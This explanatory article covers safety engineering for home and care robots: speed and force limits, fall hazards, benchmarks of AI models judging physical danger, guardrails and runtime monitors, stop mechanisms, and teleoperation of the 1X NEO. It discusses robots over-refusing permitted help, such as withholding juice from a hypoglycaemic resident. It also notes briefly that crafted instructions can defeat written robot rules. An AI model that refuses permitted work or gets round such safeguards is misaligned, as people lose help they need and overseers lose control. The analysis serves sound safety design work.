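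Engineers can rearrange the formula to find the highest safe speed at each distance. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) uses a person moving at 1.6 metres per second, a robot that reacts in 0.15 seconds and brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared, and a margin of 0.25 metres. The robot may then approach at 1.4 metres per second when the person is 2 metres away and at 0.57 metres per second when they are 1 metre away, but it must stand still at 0.49 metres.

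Limiting a robot's speed near people can greatly reduce how much work it does. Parma and colleagues simulated a robot arm that moved objects back and forth near a person for 15,000 seconds. Under the standard speed rule, the arm completed 41 laps. With another controller, which allowed it to swerve off its path, it completed 994.

### Corridors and kitchens

If a robot takes up half of a corridor 1 metre wide, anyone who squeezes past comes within half a metre of it. Even the slower robot needs 0.75 metres, so it must stop each time and wait until the person has passed. A kitchen of 3 by 4 metres is hardly better. One person standing in the middle rules out about half of the floor for the faster robot, and a second person could rule out most of the rest, which would keep people safe but delay the robot's work.

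Homes also lack the sensors that the ISO method needs. Marvel and Norcross, who analysed the method, describe it as a task for external observer systems built into a robot's work cell. Few families would install laser scanners along their skirting boards, so a home robot has to rely mostly on sensors on its own body, and its arms or a laundry basket can block their view.

A robot that keeps its distance also can't hand anyone a cup or help them out of a chair. In Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion*, the roboticist Melonee Wise explains that warehouse transporters stay safe by avoiding contact, but the whole value of a humanoid comes from touching things. Designers of robots for close work therefore allow contact and limit its force.

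### Limiting the force of contact

Power and force limiting keeps any contact between robot and person below set limits. ISO's tables cover 29 regions of the body and use the onset of pain as their measure, according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026). The tables distinguish an impact, after which the body part can move away, such as a shove on the upper arm, from clamping, in which it can't, such as a hand caught between the gripper and a drawer. A robot that freezes on contact would keep the hand trapped, so after clamping it needs to open or back off.

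*Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) explains how a force limit becomes a speed limit. The body region acts like a spring, and the robot may bring no more energy into the collision than the spring can absorb before the force reaches its limit. This gives a top speed of

*v* = *F* / √(*mk*)

where *F* is the permitted force, *k* is the stiffness of the body region, and *m* combines the moving masses of the robot (*r*) and the body part (*b*) as *rb*/(*r* + *b*).

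A robot arm with a moving mass of 10 kg may bump into an adult's chest at no more than 0.63 metres per second. This assumes, in line with ISO's 2016 tables, that the chest may take 280 newtons for a moment, has a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and moves with 40 kg of body, which gives an effective combined mass of 8 kg. If the person has their back to a wall, the limit falls to 0.28 metres per second because they can't recoil and the permitted force is half as large. A 70 kg humanoid that walks into the same chest with its full mass is limited to 0.35 metres per second, less than a quarter of a person's walking pace. Strong, heavy robots can therefore use this method only if they move slowly near people.

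The risk of injury from contact also depends on what the robot is holding. IBF Solutions explains that force limits usually govern broad contact, such as with a padded arm, while pressure limits govern edges and points. A push of 50 newtons through a flat pad of 10 square centimetres, roughly 3 cm by 3 cm, is gentle. The same push through a knife tip of 1 square millimetre produces a thousand times the pressure. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the current ISO standard treats safe contact as a property of the whole application, including the tool and the workpiece. A maker therefore can't truthfully sell an arm as "safe to touch" without knowing what its owner will put in the gripper.

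The pain thresholds come from tests on 100 healthy adults at the University of Mainz, and the tables give no separate values for children or frail people. Pain is a cautious limit for a healthy adult because it normally starts well before injury, but the gap may be much smaller for someone with brittle bones or very thin skin. A push that a younger person would barely notice can also knock an 85-year-old off balance, and the tables don't account for injuries from the fall, such as a broken hip.

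A toddler's head is roughly level with the hanging hands of an adult-sized humanoid, so a movement that would brush an adult's thigh can hit a child in the face. Hartmann and colleagues note that the 2025 standard requires a specific assessment of contact with the face and head, but it does not cover homes, so makers of home robots have to choose their own lower limits. In the formula, halving the permitted force halves the permitted speed. For now, the safest course is probably to combine the two methods, with robots keeping their distance from small children and allowing light contact with adults who have agreed to it.

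### Building the limit into every command

A simple safety stop lets the robot do as it likes until it reaches a line, and then halts it. A control barrier function checks each movement command in advance and changes it only as much as safety requires. Engineers choose a quantity *h* that is positive when the situation is safe and zero at the edge of danger. The controller then accepts only commands that satisfy

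d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γh*

The left side is how fast *h* is changing, and *γ* is a positive number that sets how late the robot may brake. Near the edge, *h* is small, so the robot may approach only slowly, and at the edge it may go no further.

Suppose *h* is the distance to a person minus 0.25 metres, and *γ* is 1 per second. When the person is 0.75 metres away, *h* is 0.5 metres, so the gap may close at no more than 0.5 metres per second. If the planner sets a speed of 0.8 metres per second towards a person who is standing still, the controller reduces it to 0.5. If the person is walking towards the robot at 0.7 metres per second, the robot must back away at 0.2 or faster.

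That example ignores the time a robot needs to brake. Parma and colleagues therefore define *h* by the smallest distance the controller predicts during an emergency stop, taking the person's acceleration into account. The controller updates *h* 500 times a second. An arm dodging a person may also hit a shelf, so one version of the controller keeps the arm within a narrow tube around its planned path. This reduced the average deviation by 63% in simulation and by about half on a real arm. The comparison used recorded human movements, so nobody could react to the arm.

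The mathematical guarantee covers only the people the sensors detect, at the positions they measure, so it doesn't show that the robot will notice a crawling baby. Parma and colleagues tracked 18 points on the body with a camera and checked the person's position with a second sensor that combines radar and a camera. A child behind the sofa doesn't appear in *h*. Delays also make the measured positions wrong. If the position is 0.3 seconds old, a person walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second is already 0.48 metres closer, nearly twice the 0.25-metre margin.

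Sometimes no command satisfies the rule, for instance when somebody steps out from behind a door. Parma and colleagues' controller then brakes as hard as the motors allow. A hard stop was safe for their robot arm because it hung from the ceiling, but it might make a two-legged robot fall over.

### Why switching off a walking robot is dangerous

With most machines, cutting the power removes the danger. A fixed arm with brakes on its joints stays where it is, and a robot vacuum rolls to a halt. But a walking humanoid stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that an immediate power cut can cause a fall worse than the hazard that prompted the stop.

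Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* reports that the company added a safety controller outside the body of its humanoid robot, Digit, but that Digit would fall if it lost communication with the controller. The company then put a safety controller inside the robot and added a controlled stop, which brings Digit to rest before cutting its power. It did not consider this enough to protect people nearby. Every Digit it has deployed works behind physical barriers, although the next version is meant to share space with workers at a distance.

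The caution is due to the energy a falling robot can release. A 70 kg robot with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor can release up to 70 × 9.81 × 0.9, or about 620 joules. In the earlier example, the chest reached its force limit after absorbing about 1.6 joules. Much of the energy of a fall goes into the floor and the robot's own joints, but 1% of it would be nearly four times the energy needed to reach that limit. If the robot toppled like a rigid pole 1.8 metres tall, its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres per second. Future robots may be heavier, since Agility Robotics' *Humanoid Robots* predicts that useful ones will weigh over 100 kg.

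Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the Roomba maker iRobot, advises people in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) to stay 3 metres away from a full-sized walking robot. He adds that feeling safe beside a half-sized robot is a misleading guide to the safety of a full-sized one, because doubling every dimension multiplies the mass, and by his estimate the energy, by eight. In a fall, the energy is sixteen times as great, because the larger robot's weight also drops from twice the height. Brooks has founded companies that make wheeled robots, so he isn't a neutral judge, but the physics supports his argument.

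*Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) sorted 126 recorded accidents between people and humanoids into twelve types. Falls onto a person were the most common, with 18 events, followed by blows from an arm or torso, with 15. These counts don't show how often a humanoid falls per hour of walking, which a buyer would need to know.

### Making a fall less harmful

One remedy is to control how the robot falls. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) compared several ways of falling and found that going limp produced the highest accelerations and joint forces. In more than 5,000 simulated falls, *SafeFall* (2025) reduced the peak contact force by 68.3% compared with a robot that kept trying to walk. Both papers measured stress on the robot, but a robot that throws out an arm to protect its head and camera may hit the person next to it. These methods also need working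 motors, so they don't help when the battery fails.

If its motors still work, a robot can crouch or sit before it switches off, but the extra time increases the distance the formula requires. If the faster robot in the table needed 2 seconds to come safely to rest instead of 0.4, the required distance would grow from 1.4 metres to about 4.8 metres, which is longer than many living rooms.

Soft covers reduce the force of an impact. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*, tested a material that stays flexible in normal use and stiffens on impact. When they dropped a 5 kg weight from 1 metre onto a force sensor, the peak force was 86.8 kilonewtons on the bare sensor, 25.8 with a 6 mm layer and 11.2 with a 12 mm layer. A 42 kg humanoid fitted with the covers survived repeated falls. Unprotected joints dropped onto concrete broke after about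 20 drops, while covered joints still worked after more than 40 and left no visible damage on the concrete.

These results show that padding helps protect the robot and the floor. They probably overstate the benefit to a person, because padding makes far more difference to a hard sensor than to a body that is already soft. Padding spreads out the force of a blow, but it can't remove the weight of a robot lying on someone's leg. It still seems worth having, since it is thin and light and also protects people from ordinary knocks.

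A lighter robot releases less energy when it falls. A 30 kg robot with its centre of mass at 0.7 metres releases about 206 joules, a third of the earlier figure. A robot that light will struggle to lift heavy shopping and shouldn't try to hold up an adult. Those limits are acceptable for tidying and laundry, but the robot is still too heavy to fall on a baby safely.

A wide wheeled base with the battery mounted low does the most to prevent falls, because it keeps the robot upright when the power fails. If the centre of mass is 0.5 metres above the floor and 0.25 metres in from the edge of the base, the robot has to tilt about 27 degrees before it tips over. It can still topple if it lifts something heavy at full stretch or drives off a step, but its designers can calculate the tipping point and limit its reach and load accordingly. A robot that balances on only two wheels can fall when it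 loses power, just as a legged robot can.

The best argument for legged robots in a home is that wheeled ones can't climb stairs. Someone who lives alone in a two-storey house might reasonably accept a walking robot that moves only while they are in another room. A family with a toddler can't be sure the room will stay empty, and would do better with a wheeled robot that stays on one floor behind a stair gate.

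## Limits on action: judging whether a task is safe and allowed

A robot can obey every limit on speed, distance and force and still poison someone. It can serve chicken that has been in the sun all afternoon, give a husband his wife's heart tablets, or pour bleach into a toilet that already contains an acidic descaler, which releases chlorine gas. Distance and force sensors do not detect these hazards.

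Semantic safety, which means avoiding harm that depends on what things are and mean, matters a great deal in homes. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) cites American figures for 2023 of 62 million injuries and nearly a quarter of a million preventable deaths. More than half of such deaths typically happen at home, and the leading causes include poisoning, burns, choking, drowning and falls.

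### Safe and allowed are different questions

A robot's action can be safe without being allowed, and vice versa. Whether it is safe depends on facts about the world, such as how long cooked chicken keeps. Whether the robot may do it in a particular home or workplace depends on the robot's permitted scope and on who approved that scope.

| | Allowed | Not allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Bringing a resident a glass of water | Opening her post to save her the trouble |
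| Unsafe | Reheating leftovers that have gone off | Giving her another resident's pills |

A robot needs to check both whether a task is safe and whether it is allowed. If it checks only for danger, it will open someone's post without permission, because doing so injures nobody. A robot that is allowed to reheat food will serve unsafe leftovers if it checks only its permissions. Better knowledge doesn't solve the problem of permission, since a model could learn all of pharmacology and still lack information about whether the manager of a particular care home lets robots carry medicines.

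### The ASIMOV-2.0 benchmark

Jindal and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, published ASIMOV-2.0 in September 2025 to test how well general-purpose AI models assess physical danger. They used AI models to turn safety rules for industrial robots and injury reports from about 100 American hospitals into scenarios, pictures and videos. Human raters supplied the correct answers, and the team dropped items on which they disagreed too much.

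One scenario comes from a real case in which a three-year-old had a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to name the likely injury and its severity, then judge a proposed action, such as telling the grandmother immediately.

| Part | Items | What the model receives | What it must do | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | 319 | A written scenario and a proposed action | Identify the likely injury, its severity and the effect of the action | The three largest models averaged 92.3% on the type of injury; top models scored 74% on the effect of the action |
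| Video | 287 | A generated clip of 5 to 10 seconds | Recognise the risk and find the last moment when a robot could prevent the injury | Compared with text, accuracy was 27% lower for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% lower for GPT-5 |
| Constraints | 164 | A picture and a rule, such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg" | Point to objects that satisfy the rule | Models broke the rule in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

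The three largest models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. Smaller versions generally did worse, but a robot may need a small model if it has to react quickly or work without an internet connection. More reasoning time narrowed the gap, though a robot can't always wait for the answer. The large models also had trouble with timing. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate of the last moment to intervene was within half a second of the human answer in only 56% of the videos.

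The team designed the pictures to be difficult, and each contained at least one forbidden object. A single point on a forbidden object counted as a violation, and no robot moved. The violation rates therefore don't mean that a robot would hurt someone in four tasks out of ten. A model that pointed at nothing would have a perfect score, so the rate has to be read alongside a measure of usefulness. Google's models also generated the scenarios and videos, which may have given Gemini an advantage over its competitors.

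Eide and Holt overstate the result. They cite violation rates above 30% as evidence that models fail to recognise the limits of their authority, but the test is about whether a gripper can hold a pan and includes no nurses, owners or permissions.

### Tests of newer models

Newer models have replaced all of these. Google DeepMind introduced another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, with Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), it measures whether the planner refuses to make unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when uncertain.

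This is closer to what a robot has to do than a multiple-choice question about injuries. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* similarly treats safety as a property of a robot's decisions, and lists five options: proceed, proceed more cautiously, gather information, ask, or refuse. A robot that isn't sure about the chicken could ask how long it has been out. Asking takes a few seconds, and the robot can still throw the chicken away afterwards, but it can't undo serving the chicken once someone has eaten it.

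Google reports that its new planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, followed safety instructions and detected nearby people better than its predecessor and other frontier models. Google also reports that the planner stopped a humanoid when someone came close and resumed work only once the area was clear. These are the developer's own results. A family would want to know how often the robot fails to detect a person, and whether it detects a child half hidden by a sofa.

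Google also reports that ER 2 scored 91.3% on a test of finding the exact moment when something happens in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee. It was off by 0.96 seconds on average. If coffee flows at 50 millilitres per second, stopping 0.96 seconds late adds 48 millilitres, which could overflow onto the hand holding the cup.

*LEASH* (2026) tested six current models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, on a new safety benchmark for robots controlled by such models. Harm rates ranged from 9.06% to 76.92%, so the choice of model can change the rate more than eightfold. Rates in ordinary use would presumably be lower, because safety benchmarks concentrate on risky situations, but even the lowest benchmark rate is too high for the model to be the only safeguard.

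### Written rules, training and a second model

Developers can **give the model written rules**, sometimes called a robot constitution. The model receives the rules as text, along with the request and usually a camera image, and decides whether an action complies. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) compared sets of rules on an earlier collection of injury scenarios. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with human judgements in 92.0% of cases when given Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, and in 89.7% when given rules that Gemini had written. Random answers would have agreed in 49.2%. Both models are now old, but the result suggests that purpose-written rules will not always do better. However, *Gemini Robotics* (2025) reported improvements from using constitutions.

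These rules depend on the model interpreting them correctly. "Never mix bleach with an acid" prevents the accident in the bathroom only if the model detects that there is acidic descaler in the toilet. People can also craft instructions that defeat such rules, as *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* acknowledges. However, a household can change its rules in a minute, which is an advantage over retraining a model.

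**Training on hazard examples** builds the caution into the model. Jindal and colleagues prepared 200 examples, each with a picture, a rule and a worked answer. The answer listed the objects in the picture, marked whether each one satisfied the rule, and pointed only to those that did. The model learned to imitate these answers, and further training penalised it for pointing at anything forbidden. It then broke the rules less often than any of the major models, and its written reasoning was half as long. Its general pointing accuracy didn't change significantly, which suggests that it didn't avoid violations simply by pointing less.

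After this training, the model still receives a picture and a rule and decides which objects are acceptable. It is likely to make mistakes with hazards unlike those in its examples. The team made the training and test pictures with the same method, so the improvement may be smaller in a real bathroom. Training is also poorly suited to teaching permissions, which differ between homes and may change over time.

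**A second model** can review the proposed plan, perhaps along with the rules and a picture, and approve or reject it before the robot moves. AutoRT, a system for directing many robots at once, filters proposed tasks this way. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* cites RoboGuard, a two-stage guardrail that cut the execution of unsafe plans from 92% to below 2.5%.

A reviewer adds more if it makes different mistakes from the planner. If each independently misses 10% of hazards, only 1% of hazards will get past both. If they use the same camera image and have similar training, they may miss the same 10%, and the review achieves nothing. Without information about the descaler, any reviewer would rate "Pour cleaner into the toilet and scrub" as harmless. Reviewing plans also requires judging the effects of actions, on which the top models in ASIMOV-2.0 scored only 74%. The review ends before the robot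 starts, so it can't account for a child who walks in later.

### Permitted skills and runtime checks

**A fixed list of permitted skills** leaves much less to interpretation. The software receives the name of a skill, its settings and the type of site. In the design from *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, the software accepts, rejects or defers the request, or refers it to a person.

This works well for permissions. If the list includes cleaning the toilet with one mild product and nothing involving bleach, the robot can't cause the gas, even if its planner is wrong about what is in the bowl. But a list takes little account of circumstances. "Reheat food" covers spoiled chicken as well as fresh chicken. An entry can require the robot to check the food first, but then somebody has to build a reliable check.

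**Runtime checks** use software separate from the planner to decide whether an action may start or continue. Before the action starts, they examine the exact request, including force, speed and location. They can allow it, deny it, refer it to a person, or modify it, for instance by slowing a grasp because people are in the room. While the action runs, they monitor live sensor readings and can pause it, stop it, undo it or hand control to a person.

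These checks fail when nobody wrote the necessary rule or when the sensors miss the problem. A robot without a gas sensor could keep scrubbing in chlorine gas. *LEASH* also proposes a separate safety layer that should work with nearly any robot controlled by a general-purpose model.

The methods can be combined. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* recommends using a reasoning model for semantic safety and separate low-level controllers to prevent collisions and limit force. Permissions should ultimately depend on a list and a runtime check, because persuasive wording doesn't change their results. The robot will still need a model to judge whether food has spoiled or what is under a blanket.

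### A thousand simulated trials

*Harnessing Embodied Agents*, published in April 2026, measured how much runtime checks help. It simulated a robot arm on a wheeled base, with six skills and four types of site, and ran 1,000 randomised trials for each method. In half the trials, the robot attempted something unauthorised, such as entering a forbidden zone. In the others, something went wrong after a permitted action had started, such as the robot pressing too hard or a person coming too close.

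| Method | Unauthorised actions stopped | Violations that continued | Recovery from failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0% | 100% | 33.4% |
| Fixed rules before the start | 59.5% | 100% | 46.0% |
| Checks inside each skill | 59.5% | 64.9% | 58.0% |
| Filter modelled on AutoRT | 96.2% | 100% | 32.0% |
| Filter modelled on RoboGuard | 96.2% | 100% | 38.3% |
| Full runtime checks | 96.2% | 22.2% | 90.7% |

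The full system and both filters, which check only before an action starts, each intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions. The filters were simulated copies, so their scores don't show how the original systems would perform. The full system's advantage came from monitoring actions in progress. Of the violations that began during an action, 22.2% continued with monitoring, compared with all of them without it.

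The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The simulated monitor didn't use a camera to spot people. It detected each violation with a probability the researchers had chosen, between 0.3 and 0.9 depending on the type of site. Those probabilities averaged 0.6, so the 61.3% detection rate mostly reproduces the input. When the researchers set the probability to zero, only 79.6% of violations continued, so around 20 percentage points of the reduction can't be due to detection.

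The monitor was worst at detecting when a person came too close, the hazard that matters most in a home. It detected only 24.8% of these cases, compared with 73.5% of excessive speeds and 68.8% of excessive forces. The paper explains that the monitor checks for people only at sites marked as shared with them, and describes this as a matter of calibration. A home robot would need that setting always on, because a visitor can arrive at any time.

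The checks before an action should be fast enough not to be an obstacle. They took less than a millionth of a second in 99% of cases, and messages between programs on a real robot would add 100 to 500 millionths of a second, by the paper's estimate. That is negligible compared with a planner that takes several seconds. A check that has to consult a large model would be much slower.

Simulation leaves the hardest parts untested. On a real robot, steam can cover the camera, a wet glass can slip, and the command to stop the arm can arrive late. The researchers also chose which violations would occur, but a household will produce some that nobody thought of. They simulated human approval with random answers, so the trials don't show whether a tired nurse would approve the wrong request.

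Recovery is also easier in software. *From bits to atoms* (2026) points out that resetting a simulated trial doesn't demonstrate physical recovery. A simulator can restore a broken glass for the next run, but a real robot has to keep people away from the pieces. Even in simulation, attempts to undo an action succeeded only 53.3% of the time.

The checking software can also crash, in which case this design stops everything the robot is doing. That is sensible when the robot is carrying towels, but not when it is helping a resident out of a chair.

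### "Give me my insulin"

Suppose the care-home robot from the earlier example, which has permission to do meal rounds, brings breakfast to a woman with diabetes. She says, "Give me my insulin." Her insulin pen is on the bedside table, and the robot could pick it up.

The robot can't determine whether giving the woman insulin would be safe. The right dose depends on her blood sugar, what she is about to eat, and whether a nurse has already given her an injection. A second dose could make her blood sugar dangerously low. A model may contain all this general information about insulin but have none of the facts about her situation this morning.

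The permission question is much easier. The robot's grant covers meals and doesn't mention medicines, so it may not inject her even if doing so would be safe. An injection is also a clinical action, and Eide and Holt would let a robot assist with clinical actions only under continuous supervision by authorised staff. The developer's terms may rule it out as well. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) tells users not to use its robotics models for safety-critical work, including healthcare. The robot should check permission first, because that check is quick and rules out the injection without any medical judgement.

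**Refusal.** The robot tells her that it can't give insulin and is calling the nurse. It shouldn't lecture her about diabetes, and Eide and Holt add that it should avoid distressing her. If she insists, it still refuses, because software outside the planner blocks any skill that involves medicines. Passing her the insulin pen would break the same rule.

**Escalation** means telling someone who can help. The robot should tell the nurse who asked, in which room, and in what words. It should also mention the breakfast, because nurses often time insulin around meals. If the woman is sweating, shaking or confused, the alert should be urgent, since her blood sugar may already be low and insulin would lower it further. If the nurse doesn't answer, the robot tries the next person on its list.

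The record contains the time, the request, the rule that blocked it, whom the robot alerted and when they replied. If she asked on four mornings out of five, the manager may discover from the record that the insulin round is running late. Only the staff who care for her should be able to read it, because it contains information about her health.

### Refusing too often

If the robot refused to inject the insulin and rolled away, it would follow its rules but leave the woman without her medicine. *AgentBoundary* (2026), which tests software agents, counts a refusal as over-refusal if the agent still had a safe way to complete its authorised task, and reports it separately from unsafe behaviour and task success. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), which also tests software agents, treats a refusal as justified if a policy, a missing approval or a hazard warranted it. By those standards, the robot is right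 to refuse the injection but should still call the nurse.

A robot that does nothing gets a perfect score on a test that counts only harmful actions. In the runtime simulation, the full system allowed all 493 legitimate requests. However, the simulation clearly separated authorised from unauthorised actions, and according to the paper, false refusals should be expected in real use.

Even a low rate of false refusals can make most of a robot's refusals wrong. Suppose a care-home robot gets 200 requests a day and should refuse two of them. If it refuses both and also 5% of the other 198, it makes about ten mistaken refusals a day. Five out of every six refusals would then be wrong. If the robot calls a nurse each time it refuses, she will soon learn that its calls are rarely important, and may take longer to answer one that is, such as a call about insulin.

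Residents can also get hurt when the robot doesn't help. A man whose robot refuses to pick up his walking stick may bend down for it himself and fall. A family whose robot won't go near the kitchen knives may switch off all its safety checks, including those that stop it from mixing cleaning products.

Some refusals that seem cautious are dangerous. A care home might forbid its robot to bring sugary drinks to residents with diabetes. One evening, one of these residents feels shaky and asks for orange juice, a standard remedy for low blood sugar. A robot that follows the rule will refuse, and the resident could lose consciousness before anyone comes. The robot should bring the juice and call the nurse on the way.

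## Human supervision: stopping, taking over and operating from afar

Most plans for safe robots include a human supervisor, such as a care-home nurse, a parent, or an employee of the manufacturer watching remotely from another country. That person can approve a task before the robot starts, watch the robot do it, respond when the robot asks for help, or stop the robot. These four roles, often grouped together as "human oversight", prevent different accidents, mainly because some physical errors unfold much faster than others.

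### What each role can prevent

If a robot clearing a 75 cm high table lets a glass slip off the edge, the glass hits the floor in about 0.4 seconds. Someone watching closely may need a full second to notice, decide and press a button. Meanwhile, an arm moving at 0.5 metres per second travels half a metre, and it travels further while braking. Such accidents happen too fast for anyone to prevent by hand. A pan left on the hob or a bath left running takes minutes to do harm, so a person who looks in now and then can prevent that harm.

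**Approving** a task beforehand can prevent a bad choice of task. An owner who sees "throw out the old letters" in the robot's plan can cross it out, however fast the robot would have done it. But the situation may change after the owner approves the task, for example if a guest arrives with a dog. Approval also can't prevent clumsiness, because an owner may approve "pour the water" for a robot that nearly always spills it.

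A person watching a robot can catch errors that nobody foresaw, if the errors unfold slowly enough and the person is paying attention. Distance makes this harder. If the picture takes 0.3 seconds to reach a remote supervisor and the command takes 0.1 seconds to return, the delay alone is 0.4 seconds, which is as long as the glass takes to fall.

**Answering** a robot's requests for help takes much less of a person's time, because the robot decides when to ask. But this also means that it fails when the robot doesn't notice its own mistake. For example, a robot that mistakes descaler for water won't ask anyone before adding bleach.

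**Stopping** limits the harm from an action that has already begun. It can keep a robot from pouring more bleach, but it can't remove what is already in the bowl.

Protection against anything that happens within about a second therefore has to be automatic, through speed and force limits and monitors that act without a person. People are more useful for catching unwanted tasks, slow mistakes and problems that no sensor measures.

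### How a stop works

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three kinds of stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power to the motors immediately. A category 1 stop uses the motors to bring the machine to rest and then cuts the power, while a category 2 stop leaves the power on. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. For a standing humanoid, category 1 is usually safer, because the robot may fall if it loses power before it sits down.

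A person or the robot itself can trigger a stop in several ways, and each has weaknesses.

| Trigger | Where it helps | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Physical button on the robot | Needs no network, phone or speech | The robot is lying on it, or its arms are swinging |
| Remote stop, by app or handheld switch | Works from a safe distance | The connection drops, the battery is flat or the phone is in another room |
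| Voice command | Works for someone whose hands are full or trapped | The room is noisy, the speech software has crashed or the person can't speak |
| Automatic stop on lost connection | Works when nobody has noticed a problem | The connection is fine but the robot is doing the wrong thing |

An automatic stop usually depends on a regular signal. For example, the remote controller might send a message ten times a second, and the robot might stop if it receives none for half a second. At 0.3 metres per second, the robot would move 15 cm in that time. A shorter limit would stop it sooner but would also halt it during brief interruptions to the home Wi-Fi. A robot that runs on its own onboard software doesn't have to stop every time the connection drops, but it shouldn't start anything risky while nobody can stop it remotely.

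Whatever triggers a stop, the command must reach the motors without passing through the planner, which may be 15 seconds into its next decision. The system must also confirm that the stop has worked. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* gives the example of a user who interrupts a robot grasping a cup to say, "Not the red cup, the blue one." After requesting cancellation, the software must confirm that the first movement has ended and that the body is in a suitable holding position before the robot reaches for the blue cup. Likewise, after an emergency stop, an app should display "stopped" only once the robot's sensors show that its joints are still.

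### The collapse at the 2026 World Robot Conference

In August 2026, a humanoid robot fell onto its back during a demonstration at the World Robot Conference in Beijing and thrashed its arms and legs. NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference* (2026) reports that several engineers tried to restrain the robot and seemed unable to power it down immediately. According to a column in Mint, they had to pin it down to switch it off.

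The cause is less certain. NDTV writes that the remote-control connection "reportedly failed" and reproduces a social media post making the same claim. RIA Novosti's *В Пекине гуманоидный робот начал валяться на полу, как "капризный ребенок"* (2026) relays a video report from the Chinese portal Cnwest. The article describes the fall and the staff's failed attempts to calm the robot but doesn't mention a lost connection. Neither outlet names the maker. The robot's balance software may have kept correcting for a posture it couldn't recover from, but this is a guess.

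If the connection did fail in this incident, a remote stop that used the same connection would have failed too, and the robot should have stopped on its own. Whatever the cause, a button on the robot's back would have been underneath it, and anyone reaching for a button on its chest would have had to get past the moving arms. A handheld switch with its own radio link, and an automatic stop if that link fails, would have avoided both problems.

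The right kind of stop also changed when the robot fell. While it stood, cutting the power could have brought it down on someone. Once it was lying on the floor, it had nowhere further to fall, so it could have cut the power to its motors straight away. A humanoid should therefore detect that it is down and switch from a controlled stop to an immediate one. (If it has landed on somebody, rescuers also need to be able to move its limbs by hand.)

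The Beijing robot had several engineers around it, but in a home the only other person may be an 80-year-old who can't physically restrain a robot. The Mint column calls for a hardware switch that cuts power to movement and works without Wi-Fi, the cloud or the robot's cooperation. That seems right, except that on a standing humanoid the switch should first trigger a short controlled descent. A simple separate circuit could then cut the power after a few seconds, even if the descent has failed.

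### Remote operation of the 1X NEO

NEO, 1X's home humanoid, has built-in teleoperation. It is 168 cm tall, weighs 30 kg and costs $20,000, or $499 a month. 1X was shipping it by September 2026, according to Eide and Holt.

SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, written after production had begun, describes how a remote session works. Owners can book 1X employees in the United States, whom the company calls "experts". They can connect only at the agreed time, and only after the owner admits them with a voice command or on a phone. The light rings at NEO's ears show a different colour while they are connected. The expert wears a virtual-reality headset, sees the home through two wide-angle cameras at about adult eye height, and moves the robot through the chore. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* adds that the expert can also hear through the robot. 1X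 promises to blur people in the picture.

1X advertises that owners, too, can monitor NEO through its app and pilot it from anywhere in the world with the app and a headset.

The coloured rings matter because people can't tell from a robot's movements who is controlling it. SMARTmania describes a Tesla event in October 2024 where humanoid robots served drinks and chatted with guests. People remotely controlled some of what the robots did, but Elon Musk didn't mention this on stage.

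An owner who lets an expert in, though, approves the whole session rather than each action the expert takes. NEO's software therefore has to limit the expert to the task the owner booked. The person at home also needs to be able to end the session immediately, without the expert's agreement. If a voice command is enough to let the expert in, a child or guest may be able to give it unless NEO checks who is speaking.

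NEO can't pick up very heavy, hot or sharp things, according to 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, in Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. SMARTmania reports that 1X has initially blocked cooking completely. These exclusions are sensible, but they rule out parts of chores that sound harmless. Taken literally, the ban on sharp things means NEO can load the plates into the dishwasher but not the knives.

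1X presents autonomous work as NEO's normal mode and remote help as the exception. Its demonstration videos show the robot taking a mug from someone and carrying it to the kitchen, watering a plant and putting dishes away. But SMARTmania reports that the first owners will get a robot that can do only basic tasks on its own and should learn more over time.

Outside observers have been more sceptical. When NEO was available only for pre-order, BGR wrote that it could do things such as opening a door by itself, but that any task taking more than 30 seconds was probably too much. Crowe (2025), in *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X's NEO humanoid*, praised its design and its manipulation under remote control, but saw a "major gap" between its abilities and the autonomous robot that 1X had promised for 2026. He had not yet seen any humanoid complete a household chore from start to finish.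 Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, was impressed by NEO's new hands, which can sense touch and control their force, but thought it still needed reliable autonomy to handle everyday chores.

These are journalists' judgements. A buyer would learn much more from an intervention rate measured by someone other than 1X over a few hundred hours in ordinary homes.

Human control doesn't make the robot quick or steady. In an early press trial that SMARTmania describes, a person in a headset controlled all of NEO's movements. The robot still took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and it almost fell while closing a dishwasher. An expert can supply the judgement that NEO's software lacks, but is still limited by the robot's balance and grip and by delayed video.

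### One operator and ten robots

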